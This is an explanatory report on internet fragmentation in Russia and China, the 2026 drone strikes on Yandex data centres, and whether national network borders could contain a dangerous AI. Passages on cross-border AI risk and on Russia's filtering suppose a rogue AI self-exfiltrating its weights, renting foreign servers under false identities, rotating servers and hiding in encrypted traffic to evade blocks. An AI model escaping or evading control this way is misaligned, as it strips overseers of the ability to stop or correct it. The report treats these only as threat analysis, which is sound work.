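# Network fragmentation and cross-border risks from AI systems

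## What network fragmentation is and how AI risks cross borders

Network fragmentation is the division of internet, cloud or AI services into national or bloc-level parts that exchange less with one another, or exchange only what a state permits. Its most developed form is the sovereign internet, a national network that the state can filter, manage centrally and, in principle, run while disconnected from the rest of the world. Russia, China and Iran have each built some version of one. Many other governments now want more limited independence for their cloud computing and AI models.

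Network fragmentation matters for AI safety because AI systems, and the people who misuse them, work across borders. A rogue AI acts outside the control of its developers and users, while a misused AI does harm because a person or state directs it to. Either could start in one country and do damage in another. A divided network might contain the damage, but it might also hinder the people trying to stop it.

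### How the internet joins separate networks

The internet consists of separately run networks, with no centre, whose operators agree to carry each other's traffic. Engineers call each network an autonomous system, meaning a set of addresses with a single policy for how traffic reaches them. An internet provider, a university or a cloud company may run one. In *BGP in 2025*, Huston (2026) counted about 77,900 of them at the start of 2026. About 11,400 carry traffic for other networks, and the rest carry only their own.

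These networks learn how to reach one another through a shared routing protocol, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each network announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach. A neighbour compares the announcement with the paths it already has, keeps the better one, and tells its own neighbours about any change, listing itself as the next stop. When a path disappears, the network that lost it sends a withdrawal, and its neighbours look for another path. If they find none, they send withdrawals too, and the addresses drop out of routing tables around the world. There is no master map, and Huston stresses that every network has its own view of the whole.

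The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people type into the numerical addresses routers need. To open example.org, a computer sends the name to a resolver, usually one that the internet provider runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server to find the directory for .org, queries that directory to find the server with the records for example.org, and gets the address from that server.

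Two networks can exchange traffic over a private link, pay a third network to carry it, or connect at an internet exchange point, a site with shared switches where many networks swap traffic directly. Traffic between continents travels mostly through undersea cables. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counts about 500 of these cables, with a combined length of more than 1.7 million kilometres, and says they carry more than 99% of worldwide data traffic (*International Advisory Body approves landmark report to strengthen submarine cable resilience*, 2026).

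Although the internet is nominally decentralised, its infrastructure is rather concentrated in particular buildings. On 7 July 2025 a fire at the Ramses exchange in Cairo killed four people and disrupted telecommunications in Egypt. The damage appeared in the global routing table as an anomaly in four Egyptian networks. A state that controls a few such buildings can cause similar disruption deliberately.

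### The layers at which a network can divide

Cables and routes are the lowest layer. The Tony Blair Institute, in *The Open Internet on the Brink* (2021), warned that division was moving down to standards, chips and cables, where it is much harder to undo. Governments can later amend a regulation to match a neighbour's, but re-laying a cable is expensive. The institute's example was American pressure on Europe over the Peace Cable, which runs overland from China to Pakistan and then undersea to France.

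A split in names would be worse for ordinary users. *Internet Fragmentation and Cybersecurity* (Dominioni, 2023), a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, ranks rival name systems among the worst possible forms of fragmentation because two people typing the same name could land on different sites. National numbering schemes would break global reachability altogether, though Dominioni considers them a remote possibility. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, told Hiebert (2026) in *The Splinternet Has Arrived* that the name system and the regional registries that hand out addresses "have remained truly global".

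Filtering blocks selected traffic in transit but leaves the cables, routes and domain names in place. China's Great Firewall does this at the national border, and Russia's TSPU equipment does it inside operators' networks.

Data laws fragment the network through legal rules rather than equipment. Many countries require companies to store residents' data within their borders, but the location of data does not by itself determine who controls it. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, servers that US companies own or operate abroad remain subject to US authority. This is one reason Europeans discuss sovereign clouds, which are cloud services designed so that foreign companies and governments cannot control them or read the data they hold.

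Routine bureaucracy can also close clouds to outsiders. *Split Skies* (Kempen, Schumann and Holz, 2026) describes an attempt in 2025 to rent ordinary virtual machines inside China for a measurement project. Alibaba Cloud flagged the researchers' account as suspicious after its first automated requests, asked for bank statements before it would unblock the account, and then judged that the statements showed too little money. The researchers switched to Tencent, which let them in. The network there blocked name lookups for some destinations and throttled GitHub, the American site where they kept some of their software.

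Chips are a newer layer of fragmentation. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, describes how the United States restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China, and how Chinese engineers then gained access to the banned chips by renting them through cloud services. The Biden administration tried to close this loophole with a new framework in January 2025, but the Trump administration revoked it that May.

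Access to the AI models themselves is at the top. A supplier's government can cut it off, as the US government did in 2026 when it blocked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic. The receiving country's government can also keep a model out, and foreign companies often struggle to release AI models in China.

A country can be closed at one of these layers and open at another, so calling it "fragmented" means little without naming the layer. García-Herrero (2026), in *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI*, argues that policy can isolate hardware supply chains while software continues to cross borders. China, for example, runs a heavily filtered network, but by late 2025, according to Hiebert, its open-source models had overtaken American ones in global popularity. Researchers measure even the ordinary web layer by layer. Akiwate and Habib (2024), in *On the Centralization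 and Regionalization of the Web*, studied hosting, DNS, top-level domains and certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for a site's identity) in 150 countries and found large differences from place to place.

### Filtering, throttling and disconnection

Filtering, throttling and disconnection affect traffic differently, though news reports tend to call them all "shutdowns". Filtering drops traffic that matches a list or pattern and lets the rest through. Throttling slows traffic until it is of little use. Disconnection removes the path, either because operators withdraw their routes or switch off the links.

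The milder kinds have occurred in Russia. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports 80 disruptions across 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026. The count comes from Amnezia, which sells tools for getting around blocks and so has an interest in the subject. Mobile service was disrupted most, while wired lines often kept working. In some places speeds fell so far that only basic text would load.

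Iran went much further, imposing an 88-day blackout that it began to lift gradually in the spring of 2026 (Amjadi, 2026, *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran*). Some Iranian computers could still communicate during the blackout because the government has built a domestic substitute, the National Information Network, which offers banking, health care and a small set of approved apps. Cutting a country off from the world does not necessarily shut down its internal network, so a program already running on a server inside the country could survive the cutoff.

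Such measures are becoming common. Access Now's *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025* lists 313 shutdowns in 52 countries that year, up from 304 in 2024. The extent of partial measures is harder to know. The Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* notes that public traffic data may be too limited to confirm sophisticated throttling, mobile restrictions or blocks on single platforms.

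### How an AI risk crosses a border

An AI risk can get from one country to another in at least four ways:

1. A person abroad uses a hosted model.
2. Someone downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
3. An AI agent acts on foreign systems.
4. A system copies itself to foreign computers.

A hosted model stays on the company's servers, and only questions and answers cross the border. The company can therefore close a user's account, its government can order it to do so, and the user's government can block the service. But some harms require only an answer from the model. If a model helped someone design a pathogen, any resulting outbreak would spread through the air and by touch, and network filters could not stop it.

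An open-weight model has to cross a border only once. After downloading it, a user can run it offline, alter it, or give a neighbour a copy on a disk. A border filter that blocks the download site makes the model harder for each new user to get, but it does not affect copies already inside the country, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

Agents are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands, logging in to accounts or sending messages. An agent in one country can attack a hospital in another while its model stays where it is. The traffic it sends across the border looks like ordinary web requests or emails, so a filter can stop it only by recognising the attack's pattern or by also blocking a lot of innocent traffic. The agent might be following a criminal's orders or might have escaped its developer's control, and the two would look much the same to the hospital.

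Self-copying is the most demanding of the four. The system would have to get hold of its own parameters, transfer a very large file without being stopped, and find a machine abroad with chips powerful enough to run it. It could break into such a machine or rent one under a false identity. This last step is plausible because rented chips have already undermined export controls, as the Chinese case shows. Alibaba's strict identity checks stopped Kempen and colleagues, and similar checks would plausibly hinder a runaway AI too. But once a copy is running abroad, the developer and its government need someone else's cooperation to remove it.

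A barrier that works well against one kind of crossing can therefore be useless against another. Control over accounts matters most for hosted models, while control over computing power matters most for models that copy themselves. For agents, much depends on how well the target has secured its own systems, which is not a matter of borders.

### What states want from AI sovereignty

Few of the barriers now going up have much to do with any of this. Tanner and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that give a country more capacity to make its own decisions about AI, short of literal self-sufficiency. They find four motives:

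- National security comes first in their account. Governments fear foreign disruption and surveillance, and few want an adversary's AI managing the power grid.
- Economic policy is another: states want some of the jobs and profits, and do not want to be mere consumers of foreign products.
- Some states want models that fit their language and culture. Singapore built its SEA-LION models partly to avoid a "West Coast American bias".
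- And some hope that a domestic AI industry will win them a louder voice when international rules are written.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, comes closer to addressing shared danger. It draws on a workshop that the program held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. The memo concludes that the debate in many middle powers and emerging economies centers on dependence and subordination rather than on cyberattacks, biosecurity or rogue AI agents. When Fable was blocked, for example, other governments worried more about Washington holding a "kill switch" over their access to AI than about what made the model dangerous.

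Hardly anyone thinks a country can develop AI entirely on its own. Tanner and colleagues judge full independence structurally infeasible for almost any country, since minerals, chips, data and talent come from so many places. They warn of isolated "AI islands" with incompatible standards, and recommend that countries manage their dependence instead. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) likewise treats sovereignty as a strategic capacity, with interoperability as one of its pillars. *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026), an essay by the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, calls the push for a separate AI industry in every nation "backward and counterproductive", though the United States gains most when other countries keep buying AI from abroad.

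If states draw their digital borders to protect industries, languages and bargaining power, there is no particular reason to expect those borders to contain a dangerous AI system. Any containment would be a side effect, though it could still be useful.

### Firebreak or obstacle

Governments are the main source of the claim that network borders stop threats from spreading, as a firebreak stops a forest fire. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes how Beijing and Moscow have promoted "cyber sovereignty" at the United Nations for years. Governments of every type now defend localisation and blocking as security measures. They reason that fewer paths into a network give attacks fewer ways to arrive, and that a state with a control point can close it quickly without anyone's permission.

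Some scholars have also defended fragmentation on other grounds. Clyde Wayne Crews of the Cato Institute coined the word "splinternet" in 2001 to recommend competing networks with different rules, among which users could choose. Eli Noam of Columbia Business School, quoted in dotmagazine (2023), considers fragmentation "a return to the normal". Neither was thinking about runaway software. The firebreak argument for AI largely extends the older argument about hackers and foreign interference, so any flaws in that argument apply to it too.

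The opposing claim is that fragmentation weakens the response to shared threats. The Internet Society's *How To Protect the Internet from Becoming the Splinternet* (2022) argues that the internet depends on five properties, including a common protocol, a single distributed routing system and common global identifiers, and that isolated networks without them would hinder collaboration. Dominioni argues that serious security incidents usually involve several countries and industries, so the people who handle them need to work together, and that a fragmented internet "closes down the venues for any potential collaboration", quoting the internet policy scholar Konstantinos Komaitis. CircleID's *The Fractured Web* adds that centralising a network in the name of security creates chokepoints that make the network easier to break.

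These arguments concern the internet in general, but Francesca Musiani, of the French National Center for Scientific Research, extends them to AI. Musiani told Hiebert that AI safety relies on large-scale international data sharing, and that if countries isolate their infrastructure, global institutions may struggle to coordinate responses or "verify compliance with international agreements". This forecast is reasonable, but nobody has yet had to manage a major AI incident across a divided network.

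A little hard evidence on a related point comes from the unsolicited traffic that Kempen and colleagues recorded on their machines over 20 days. One hosting network, Psychz Networks, sent about 502,000 packets, most of them in a four-day burst. About 481,000 reached the seven Tencent machines in mainland China, while only 2,590 reached seven other Tencent machines in Jakarta, Singapore and Bangkok. An observer without a sensor inside China would have missed almost the entire campaign. Whoever ran the campaign had aimed it at Chinese addresses, so the border did not cause this difference, but it did make it difficult to place a sensor in China.

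Both claims can be true, because a filter may stop both an attacker's traffic and an investigator's. The council's task force declared that "the era of the global internet is over" and proposed that the United States and its allies keep a trusted network among themselves. This would preserve cooperation between allies, but it would not help much with an AI system whose copies were running in a rival's data centres.

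Network fragmentation can either contain a dangerous AI or protect it from interference, depending on what people are trying to do about it. The four tasks that matter are slowing the spread of a system or an attack, detecting it and finding out who or what caused it, shutting it down, and verifying that parties to an AI agreement comply with it.

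## Russia's sovereign internet

Russia built its sovereign internet on top of an open one. Until recently, Russians could use many Western platforms, and each internet provider did its own blocking. *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026), a policy brief from the FREE Network of economics institutes, describes how the government long tried to control information while staying connected to the world, then changed its approach. Most countries' networks are more like Russia's old one than China's, so Russia is a fair guide to what a government can do to close an ordinary network.

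### From blocklists to a control room

Russia's national blocklist dates from 2012. Roskomnadzor, the communications regulator, kept a register of banned sites, and each internet provider had to block them with its own equipment. By 2019 the register contained 132,000 domain names and 324,000 IP addresses. The main technical study of the Russian system, *TSPU* (2022) by Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues, points out that providers differed a lot in what they blocked and how, so a site could be blocked on one network and available on another.

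A law that took effect in 2015 requires any service that processes Russian citizens' personal data to keep that data on servers inside Russia. This brought servers into the country and so helped determine where Russia's computing would later be. Maria Kolomychenko traces the policy through the next decade in the Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026). Roskomnadzor had already advised companies in 2014 to host their websites in Russia. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it began blocking foreign services such as Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google restricted their dealings with Russian firms. In 2025 the digital development minister proposed banning big businesses from using foreign clouds.

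The 2019 law took effect on 1 November of that year and gave the state direct control over traffic. It led to a Center for Monitoring and Management of the Public Communications Network, which answers to Roskomnadzor. The center can take over the Russian network and run it if officials see a threat to its "stability, security, and integrity". The law also required every operator to install TSPU, filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor controls remotely. A history of the restrictions by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), presents the law as a lesson the authorities drew from their failed attempt to block the messaging app Telegram in 2018.

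Roya Ensafi, a computer scientist who worked on the TSPU study, said in the University of Michigan's *How Russia's online censorship could jeopardize internet freedom worldwide* (2019) that each unit of the equipment cost only a few thousand dollars and that hundreds of providers were getting them. The aim was to cover 100% of traffic. Russia went from the idea to working equipment in three years. Ensafi worried that other countries with many private providers could copy the design, since it does not change the network's structure.

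Russia also created a national domain name system, with its own copies of the root servers. Russia's Security Council had long regarded the existing root as a threat because ICANN, an organisation based in the United States, coordinates it. If every link to the outside were cut, Russian resolvers could still use the national system to find Russian sites. The state could also edit the system so that it returned no address for a foreign site. The system cannot replace anything that exists only on a foreign server, and many web pages load scripts, fonts or login tools from other servers.

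### What happens to a packet

Suppose someone in Kazan tries to open a foreign news site that Roskomnadzor has banned. The attempt can fail at several points:

1. The phone asks a resolver for the site's numerical address. Some providers' resolvers return a false address or nothing at all.
2. If the phone gets the right address, it sends a packet towards it. Within a hop or two (a hop is one step from router to router) the packet usually reaches a TSPU box. If the address is on the box's list, the box blocks the connection.
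3. If the address is not on the list, perhaps because the site shares it with thousands of others at a cloud company, the connection opens. The phone then sends a greeting to start encryption. That greeting normally includes the site's name in readable form, and the box checks the name too.
4. When the name matches, the box can forge a message that ends the connection, silently discard the packets that follow, or slow them so much that the page never loads.

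When a site is blocked, a person in Kazan sees an error or a page that keeps loading, and can't easily tell whether the cause is a block or a technical fault.

Xue and colleagues found that the filtering boxes sit directly in the path of traffic, so packets cannot get past a box before it checks them. They identified more than a million Russian addresses behind such boxes, in 650 networks. In about 70% of cases the box was at most two hops from the user, which places it inside the local provider's network rather than at the national border. In principle, the state can therefore also filter traffic between two Russian cities, which would not pass through a filter at the border.

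Individual providers also still block sites themselves. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) reports queries to more than 59,000 Russian resolvers over two weeks in April 2024. One of the test sites was the page for Llama, Meta's open-weight AI model. TransTeleCom, one of the largest providers, and the Russian university network blocked it continuously. Rostelecom, VEON and MegaFon returned the correct address, though a TSPU box could still have blocked the page at a later step. Russia had banned Facebook and Instagram as extremist in 2022, and the Llama page was on Meta's website, so students probably lost access to it because Meta owned it rather than because of any objection to the model.

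### Rehearsals for disconnection

Russian officials have rehearsed a full cut-off several times but published very little about the results. In December 2019, less than two months after the law took effect, the communications ministry announced that a first round of tests had gone well and that ordinary users had noticed nothing. The Russian business outlet RBC reported a longer exercise between 15 June and 15 July 2021, which involved all the major telecoms companies and tested whether they could physically disconnect the Russian part of the internet. RBC's sources said this exercise was also successful.

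Russian media reported another test overnight on 5 July 2023. The websites of Russian Railways and the state agricultural watchdog went down around that time. However, the railway company blamed hackers for its outage, so the test may not have caused it.

The exercise with the clearest effects on users took place in the North Caucasus in December 2024, when people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost YouTube, Google, WhatsApp and Telegram for about a day. Some Russian services also failed, and many of the tools people normally use to get around blocks did not help.

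The Caucasus test suggests that the authorities can isolate a chosen area from most foreign services whenever they like, and keep it isolated for at least a day. It would be a stretch to conclude that the whole country could run alone for weeks. A short test at night does not show which systems will need a software update or a security certificate from abroad next month, and a region that is cut off can still use data centres in Moscow.

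### Mobile shutdowns and permitted sites

By 2025 partial disconnection had become routine. *Wielki rosyjski firewall* (2025), a report from the Warsaw research institute OSW, treats 2024 and 2025 as a turning point because the authorities began to block mobile internet regularly. Officials usually cite Ukrainian drones as the reason, which can use the mobile network to navigate or send back video.

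There is no agreed count of internet shutdowns in Russia. Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring project, recorded 2,099 mobile shutdowns in July 2025, more than six times Access Now's worldwide count for the whole year. The two presumably count different things, with Na Svyazi counting each local episode separately. Access Now also includes a shutdown only when it can attribute the event with high confidence to a deliberate government decision. According to FREE Network's brief, this method probably undercounts shutdowns in repressive countries.

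The brief therefore sets Access Now's list beside two technical datasets. IODA detects internet outages by looking for networks that disappear from the routing system or stop answering probes. OONI collects tests that volunteers run on their own devices to see which sites and apps they can reach. Each can miss disruptions that the other records, because a blocked app does not show up as an outage and a volunteer with no connection cannot upload a test. According to FREE Network, the datasets together show a sharp increase in disruptions, platform blocking and website censorship in Russia since 2022, although the increase in Access Now's data starts a year earlier.

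In September 2025 Russia's digital development ministry published a list of services that should keep working on mobile networks during a shutdown. It included the state services portal, the social network VK, the state-backed messenger Max, the big online shops and the services of Yandex, the country's largest technology company. A list of permitted services blocks everything that hasn't been approved, whereas a blocklist blocks only what has been banned. This makes it much more effective at stopping unknown software from contacting its home server, but it also cuts off almost everything else online.

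The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026) describes Russians going back to cash and paper maps because of the internet curbs. It also describes complaints about the curbs in Moscow from groups that rarely criticise the state, including pro-war reporters and regional governors. The shutdowns still continued into the autumn, though Pedler reported that they often spared wired lines. This matters for AI because data centres use wired lines, so a mobile shutdown can take millions of phones offline and leave every server in the region connected.

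### Where the system leaks

Russia's best-known failure to block a service began in April 2018, when Roskomnadzor started blocking Telegram. Meduza also gives that year, though Kolomychenko's Carnegie Endowment article dates the attempt to 2017. Telegram kept moving to new addresses at foreign cloud companies, so Roskomnadzor ordered millions of addresses blocked at Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean and others. Many unrelated Russian sites that rented space at the same companies stopped working, while Telegram stayed available. Roskomnadzor formally dropped the ban in 2020.

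Russian site owners learned from the failed block that using a foreign cloud was risky, because their own regulator might block it while targeting someone else. The block thus had the side effect of pushing computing into Russia, as the data law did.

TSPU made that sort of crude blocking less necessary, but people still reach banned sites through virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere, which opens the site for the user. The TSPU box can detect the connection to that server but not the name of the site. The censor then has to find and block the server, or learn to recognise VPN traffic by its patterns.

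Russia has restricted VPNs since 2017, though the law passed that year did not ban them outright. It required VPN companies to filter their Russian users' traffic and operators to block the companies that refused. In 2018 Roskomnadzor also prohibited providers from mentioning ways around a block on the page that notifies users of it. Neither measure ended VPN use. *Russia Wants To Build a State-Run VPN. What Could Go Wrong?* (Eckel, 2026) reports that Russians had widely embraced VPNs and that by June 2026 there was a proposal for the government to run one.

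The budget sets aside a record 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering over the next three years, which suggests that officials do not think they have solved the problem. According to Meduza, the digital development ministry also wants people who use VPNs to pay much more for mobile internet, and another plan would have the Federal Security Service closely supervise companies' internal networks.

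Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry considers limiting foreign internet traffic for Russian users* (2026), citing Forbes Russia, describes a broader plan that the ministry was discussing in October 2026. It would send all traffic from foreign domains through TSPU and restrict a user's foreign traffic above a certain limit. The appeal of a cap is that it would hit VPNs without anyone having to recognise them, because VPN use looks like foreign traffic to an operator. The ministry has said it is too early to know what the final bill will contain. If Forbes Russia's description is accurate, some foreign traffic presumably still does not pass through TSPU, seven years after a law that was meant to cover all of it.

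People in the industry also doubt that anyone can define foreign traffic properly. A technical expert at RKS Global told Forbes Russia that a Russian website on a server abroad would count as foreign, while a server rented in Russia would count as domestic. The rule would sort traffic by the server's location rather than by who controls the server.

### The strikes on Yandex

In October 2026 Ukraine struck Yandex data centres. The Russian defence ministry had said in September that it had bombed data centres belonging to the Ukrainian companies Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, and Kyiv described its strikes as retaliation. Benson (2026) notes in *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* that Ukraine had for months been hitting infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on, but had not previously attacked their data centres.

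Drones hit the Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, on the night of 7 October. The building caught fire and the company shut it down. Yandex's connectivity fell to about 70% of normal, according to measurements by the monitoring group NetBlocks reported in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Yandex moved work to its other sites and said they were operating normally. On 9 October drones hit a second centre, in the Kaluga region, and disabled part of it. On 11 October they hit a third, in Vladimir, which went down completely. No employees were injured.

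Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that Yandex regularly ran drills in which it switched off one of its six data centres and shifted the load to the other five. The drone strikes knocked out two and a half of them in four days, which Yandex had not planned for. After the third strike, its cloud platform went into emergency mode, which one analyst took to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. Kolomychenko estimates that Yandex lost almost half of its infrastructure.

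The effects went well beyond Yandex because its cloud hosts more than 50,000 businesses. Yandex also runs maps, email, taxi and payment services, and people could not order a cab or reach their money in Yandex Pay. The supermarket chain Magnit, the property site Cian and the website of St Petersburg's airport all had trouble. DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), an analysis by a research group under Vili Lehdonvirta, a professor at Aalto University and Oxford, reports that glucose monitors were affected too. It also describes failures outside Russia, which Russia's policy of keeping its data in the country had not prevented. Taxi and food delivery apps stopped working in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. In Tajikistan, about 11% of public-sector domains appear to have used Yandex for email in 2025.

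All three of Yandex's AI supercomputers were in the Sasovo and Vladimir buildings. Yandex had used them to train large neural networks, and they ranked 101st, 134th and 161st in the world in June 2026, according to Feoktistov's *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (2026). Specialists who spoke to the outlet T-invariant thought that fire and smoke had probably seriously damaged all three. Yandex cools its machines with outside air, which may have carried soot into the electronics. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), which republished T-invariant's article, gives estimates of months to clean the machines and years to replace ruined Nvidia chips, because equipment is scarce. Yandex had moved all three to a new location by late October, but how much of them still works is not public.

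The ordinary services recovered faster than early forecasts suggested. The newspaper Kommersant had cited experts who expected replacing the damaged equipment to take about six months. But by 29 October Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). By 2 December it had restored access to 99.99% of the files on its consumer storage service, Yandex Disk, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

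Some business customers lost data. Yandex said in November that it had restored 97.16% of customer data in its cloud and could not restore the rest. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex also withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

### Why Ukraine lost less

Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres temporarily cut off about 100,000 households. Kolomychenko attributes part of the difference to policy. In the first months of the full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian government moved its internet servers and critical data abroad, where strikes on Ukraine could not destroy them, and private companies followed. DIESL says that core state systems moved to American cloud providers and that the country's largest bank reportedly moved to them too.

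Russian companies had little chance to host their data abroad. The data law kept personal data in Russia, sanctions made foreign hosting hard to buy, and Roskomnadzor blocked some of the foreign clouds that remained. Yandex had a data centre in Finland, but it lost its power supply after the invasion of Ukraine. The location of data centres within Russia increases the risk. An industry source told Kommersant that 80 to 90% of commercial data-centre capacity is in the European part of the country, which is the part nearest to Ukraine, and mainly around Moscow and St Petersburg.

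The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Yandex is far bigger than the Ukrainian internet providers that Russia hit, so a successful strike on it would have hurt more people under any data law. No law required Yandex to put three supercomputers in two buildings. DIESL found that only about 5% of Russian public-sector domains depend directly on Yandex for email or content delivery, so the state's own systems may be much less exposed than the taxi apps that the public uses. International clouds are also vulnerable to attack. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and six months later the company told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

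The recovery figures also complicate the argument for moving abroad. Yandex says that customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, and that the 2.84% belonged to customers with no backups on the platform. A second copy inside Russia was therefore enough to save the data, at least against three strikes, but it did not keep services running in the meantime. Sovereignty had ruled out the easiest safeguard, backup capacity abroad, and Yandex and its customers had not built enough of it at home. The company has since turned on backups by default and is expanding its cloud to new sites in the Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

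### What the switch could do about an AI system

As far as is publicly known, Russia has never used any of this machinery against a dangerous AI system. Its record with websites and apps is still useful evidence of how such an attempt would go.

Roskomnadzor could act against a foreign AI service faster than most governments could. It can filter traffic at its own discretion, and because it controls the equipment in providers' networks, it does not need to persuade hundreds of them one by one. If criminals were using a model hosted abroad to attack Russian hospitals, the control centre could add the service to its blocklists, and most Russians would soon lose access to it. The same method would cut a rogue AI off from its instructions if they came from one known server abroad.

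TSPU matches addresses, names and traffic patterns that officials have already identified, so they must first know what to block. An AI agent that rented a new server each time it lost one would be doing what Telegram did in 2018, and might do it much faster. Russia's filters have improved since then, but they still have to let through a lot of encrypted foreign traffic that companies need for their ordinary work. VPN users successfully hide in this traffic, and an AI system might too, in which case the filters may only delay it. Warnings from foreign experts would help Roskomnadzor identify what to block, but the main international association of incident response teams suspended its Russian members in 2022.

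The direction of the filtering is also a problem, because Russia designed the system to stop people inside the country from reading foreign sites. If a rogue AI rented a server in Moscow, the proposed cap on foreign traffic would treat that server as domestic. The list of permitted sites would work even less well if the AI were running inside a large Russian cloud. In a shutdown, approved Russian services stay reachable and nearly everything foreign is blocked, so the AI could keep its connection to the Russian public while investigators outside the country lost theirs. Officials could remove the cloud from the list, but that would cut off the services the list exists to protect.

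Concentration makes the largest AI systems easy to find. In September 2026, Yandex's three supercomputers were in two buildings, so an official who wanted to stop a model running on them would have had only two places to visit. It also made them easy to target, and Ukrainian drones disabled or nearly disabled all three within four days. Yandex's new regional sites should make the next attack less damaging, but they will also give investigators more places to search for an unwanted copy of a model. A system small enough to run on ordinary servers could already be in any of nearly 200 data centres.

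## China's filtered internet

China's government decided how Chinese networks would connect to the world when very few people were online, so it did not have to close an open network later, as Russia did. A 1996 regulation required international traffic to use gateways that the telecommunications ministry provided, and today a handful of state-owned carriers run most of the links abroad. To filter traffic at the border, officials need equipment in only a few large networks that the state already controls. Russia had thousands of private providers, so it had to install filtering equipment in hundreds of networks.

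*A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) describes the Great Firewall as a collection of devices in the networks along China's border. They inspect traffic that enters or leaves the country but, unlike Russia's TSPU boxes, not domestic traffic.

China's border filter can block Google or YouTube while disrupting few daily routines because people there use domestic services, such as Baidu for search, Weibo for posting and Douyin for videos. By contrast, when Russia blocked foreign cloud addresses in 2018, it broke Russian sites that depended on them.

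Chinese companies also do much of the policing. Websites hosted in China must register with the authorities. A company that offers a generative AI service to the public must file its algorithm and pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that regulators removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts in one campaign. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened their review of their chatbots' training data and output, and app stores rechecked apps they already carried. Xinhua is a state news agency, and its figures don't show how much the regulators missed.

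Chinese officials can shut down AI services very quickly by giving orders to companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, reports that a July 2026 rule forced ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their AI-companion apps. Officials did not need the Great Firewall because the companies shut down the apps themselves.

### How the Great Firewall blocks a connection

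The Great Firewall uses several methods, which act at successive stages of a connection.

China's filtering starts with false DNS answers. When a lookup for a banned name crosses the border, a device there sends back a useless address. The device works from a copy of the traffic, so it doesn't stop the real lookup or the real answer. *Wallbleed* (Fan, Sippe and colleagues, 2025) explains that computers accept the first answer they get, and the false one arrives first because it is sent from closer to the user. This stops most people who use ordinary settings, but not a program that already has the right address.

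China also uses address blocking, in which equipment at the border blocks traffic to listed numerical addresses, however the user learned them. But as Russia found when it tried to block Telegram, a block may also cut off unrelated sites that share the address, and the banned service can move to a new one.

The filter can distinguish between sites that share an IP address by inspecting the connection request. Like Russia's boxes, it reads the site's name in the greeting that opens an encrypted connection and compares it with a blocklist. It checks unencrypted web requests in the same way. It cannot read pages or messages once encryption starts. The greeting does not include the page requested, so the filter has to block all of an encrypted site or none of it.

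If the name is on the list, the filter sends forged resets. A reset is an ordinary message that one computer sends another to end a connection. Each end receives one that appears to come from the other, and both close the connection. The filter can do this without delaying traffic, which is useful at a border that carries a whole country's data. However, the method depends on the software at each end acting on the forged message. Russia's boxes, which sit directly in the path, can discard the packets instead.

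The filter also tries to detect VPNs and similar encrypted tunnels, because they hide the site's name. It looks for traffic with a tunnel's statistical pattern and connects to suspected servers to test how they respond. Wu and colleagues call this a "seemingly endless cat-and-mouse game" and note that developers have found defences against the test connections. Stricter detection would catch more tunnels but would probably also block more legitimate software whose encrypted traffic looks similar.

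### The block of August 2025

On August 20, 2025, China's internet filter blocked all connections on port 443 between China and the outside world for about 74 minutes, instead of blocking selectively. A port is a number that tells a computer which service a connection is for, and 443 is the standard one for encrypted web traffic. *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* (Wu, 2025) documents the forged resets used in the block, which began at about 00:34 Beijing time and had ended by 01:48.

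Wu tested the block while it was happening, from a rented Tencent machine in Beijing and from several places abroad. When the Beijing machine tried to reach a foreign server, its opening packet triggered three forged reset packets, and the server's reply triggered three more. The genuine reply arrived about a tenth of a second after the first forgeries, when the Beijing machine had already closed the connection. Other common ports, including those for unencrypted web pages and remote login, kept working.

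TechRadar's *China cut itself off from the global internet for an hour* reports that the block also disrupted services that rely on servers abroad, such as Apple's and Tesla's.

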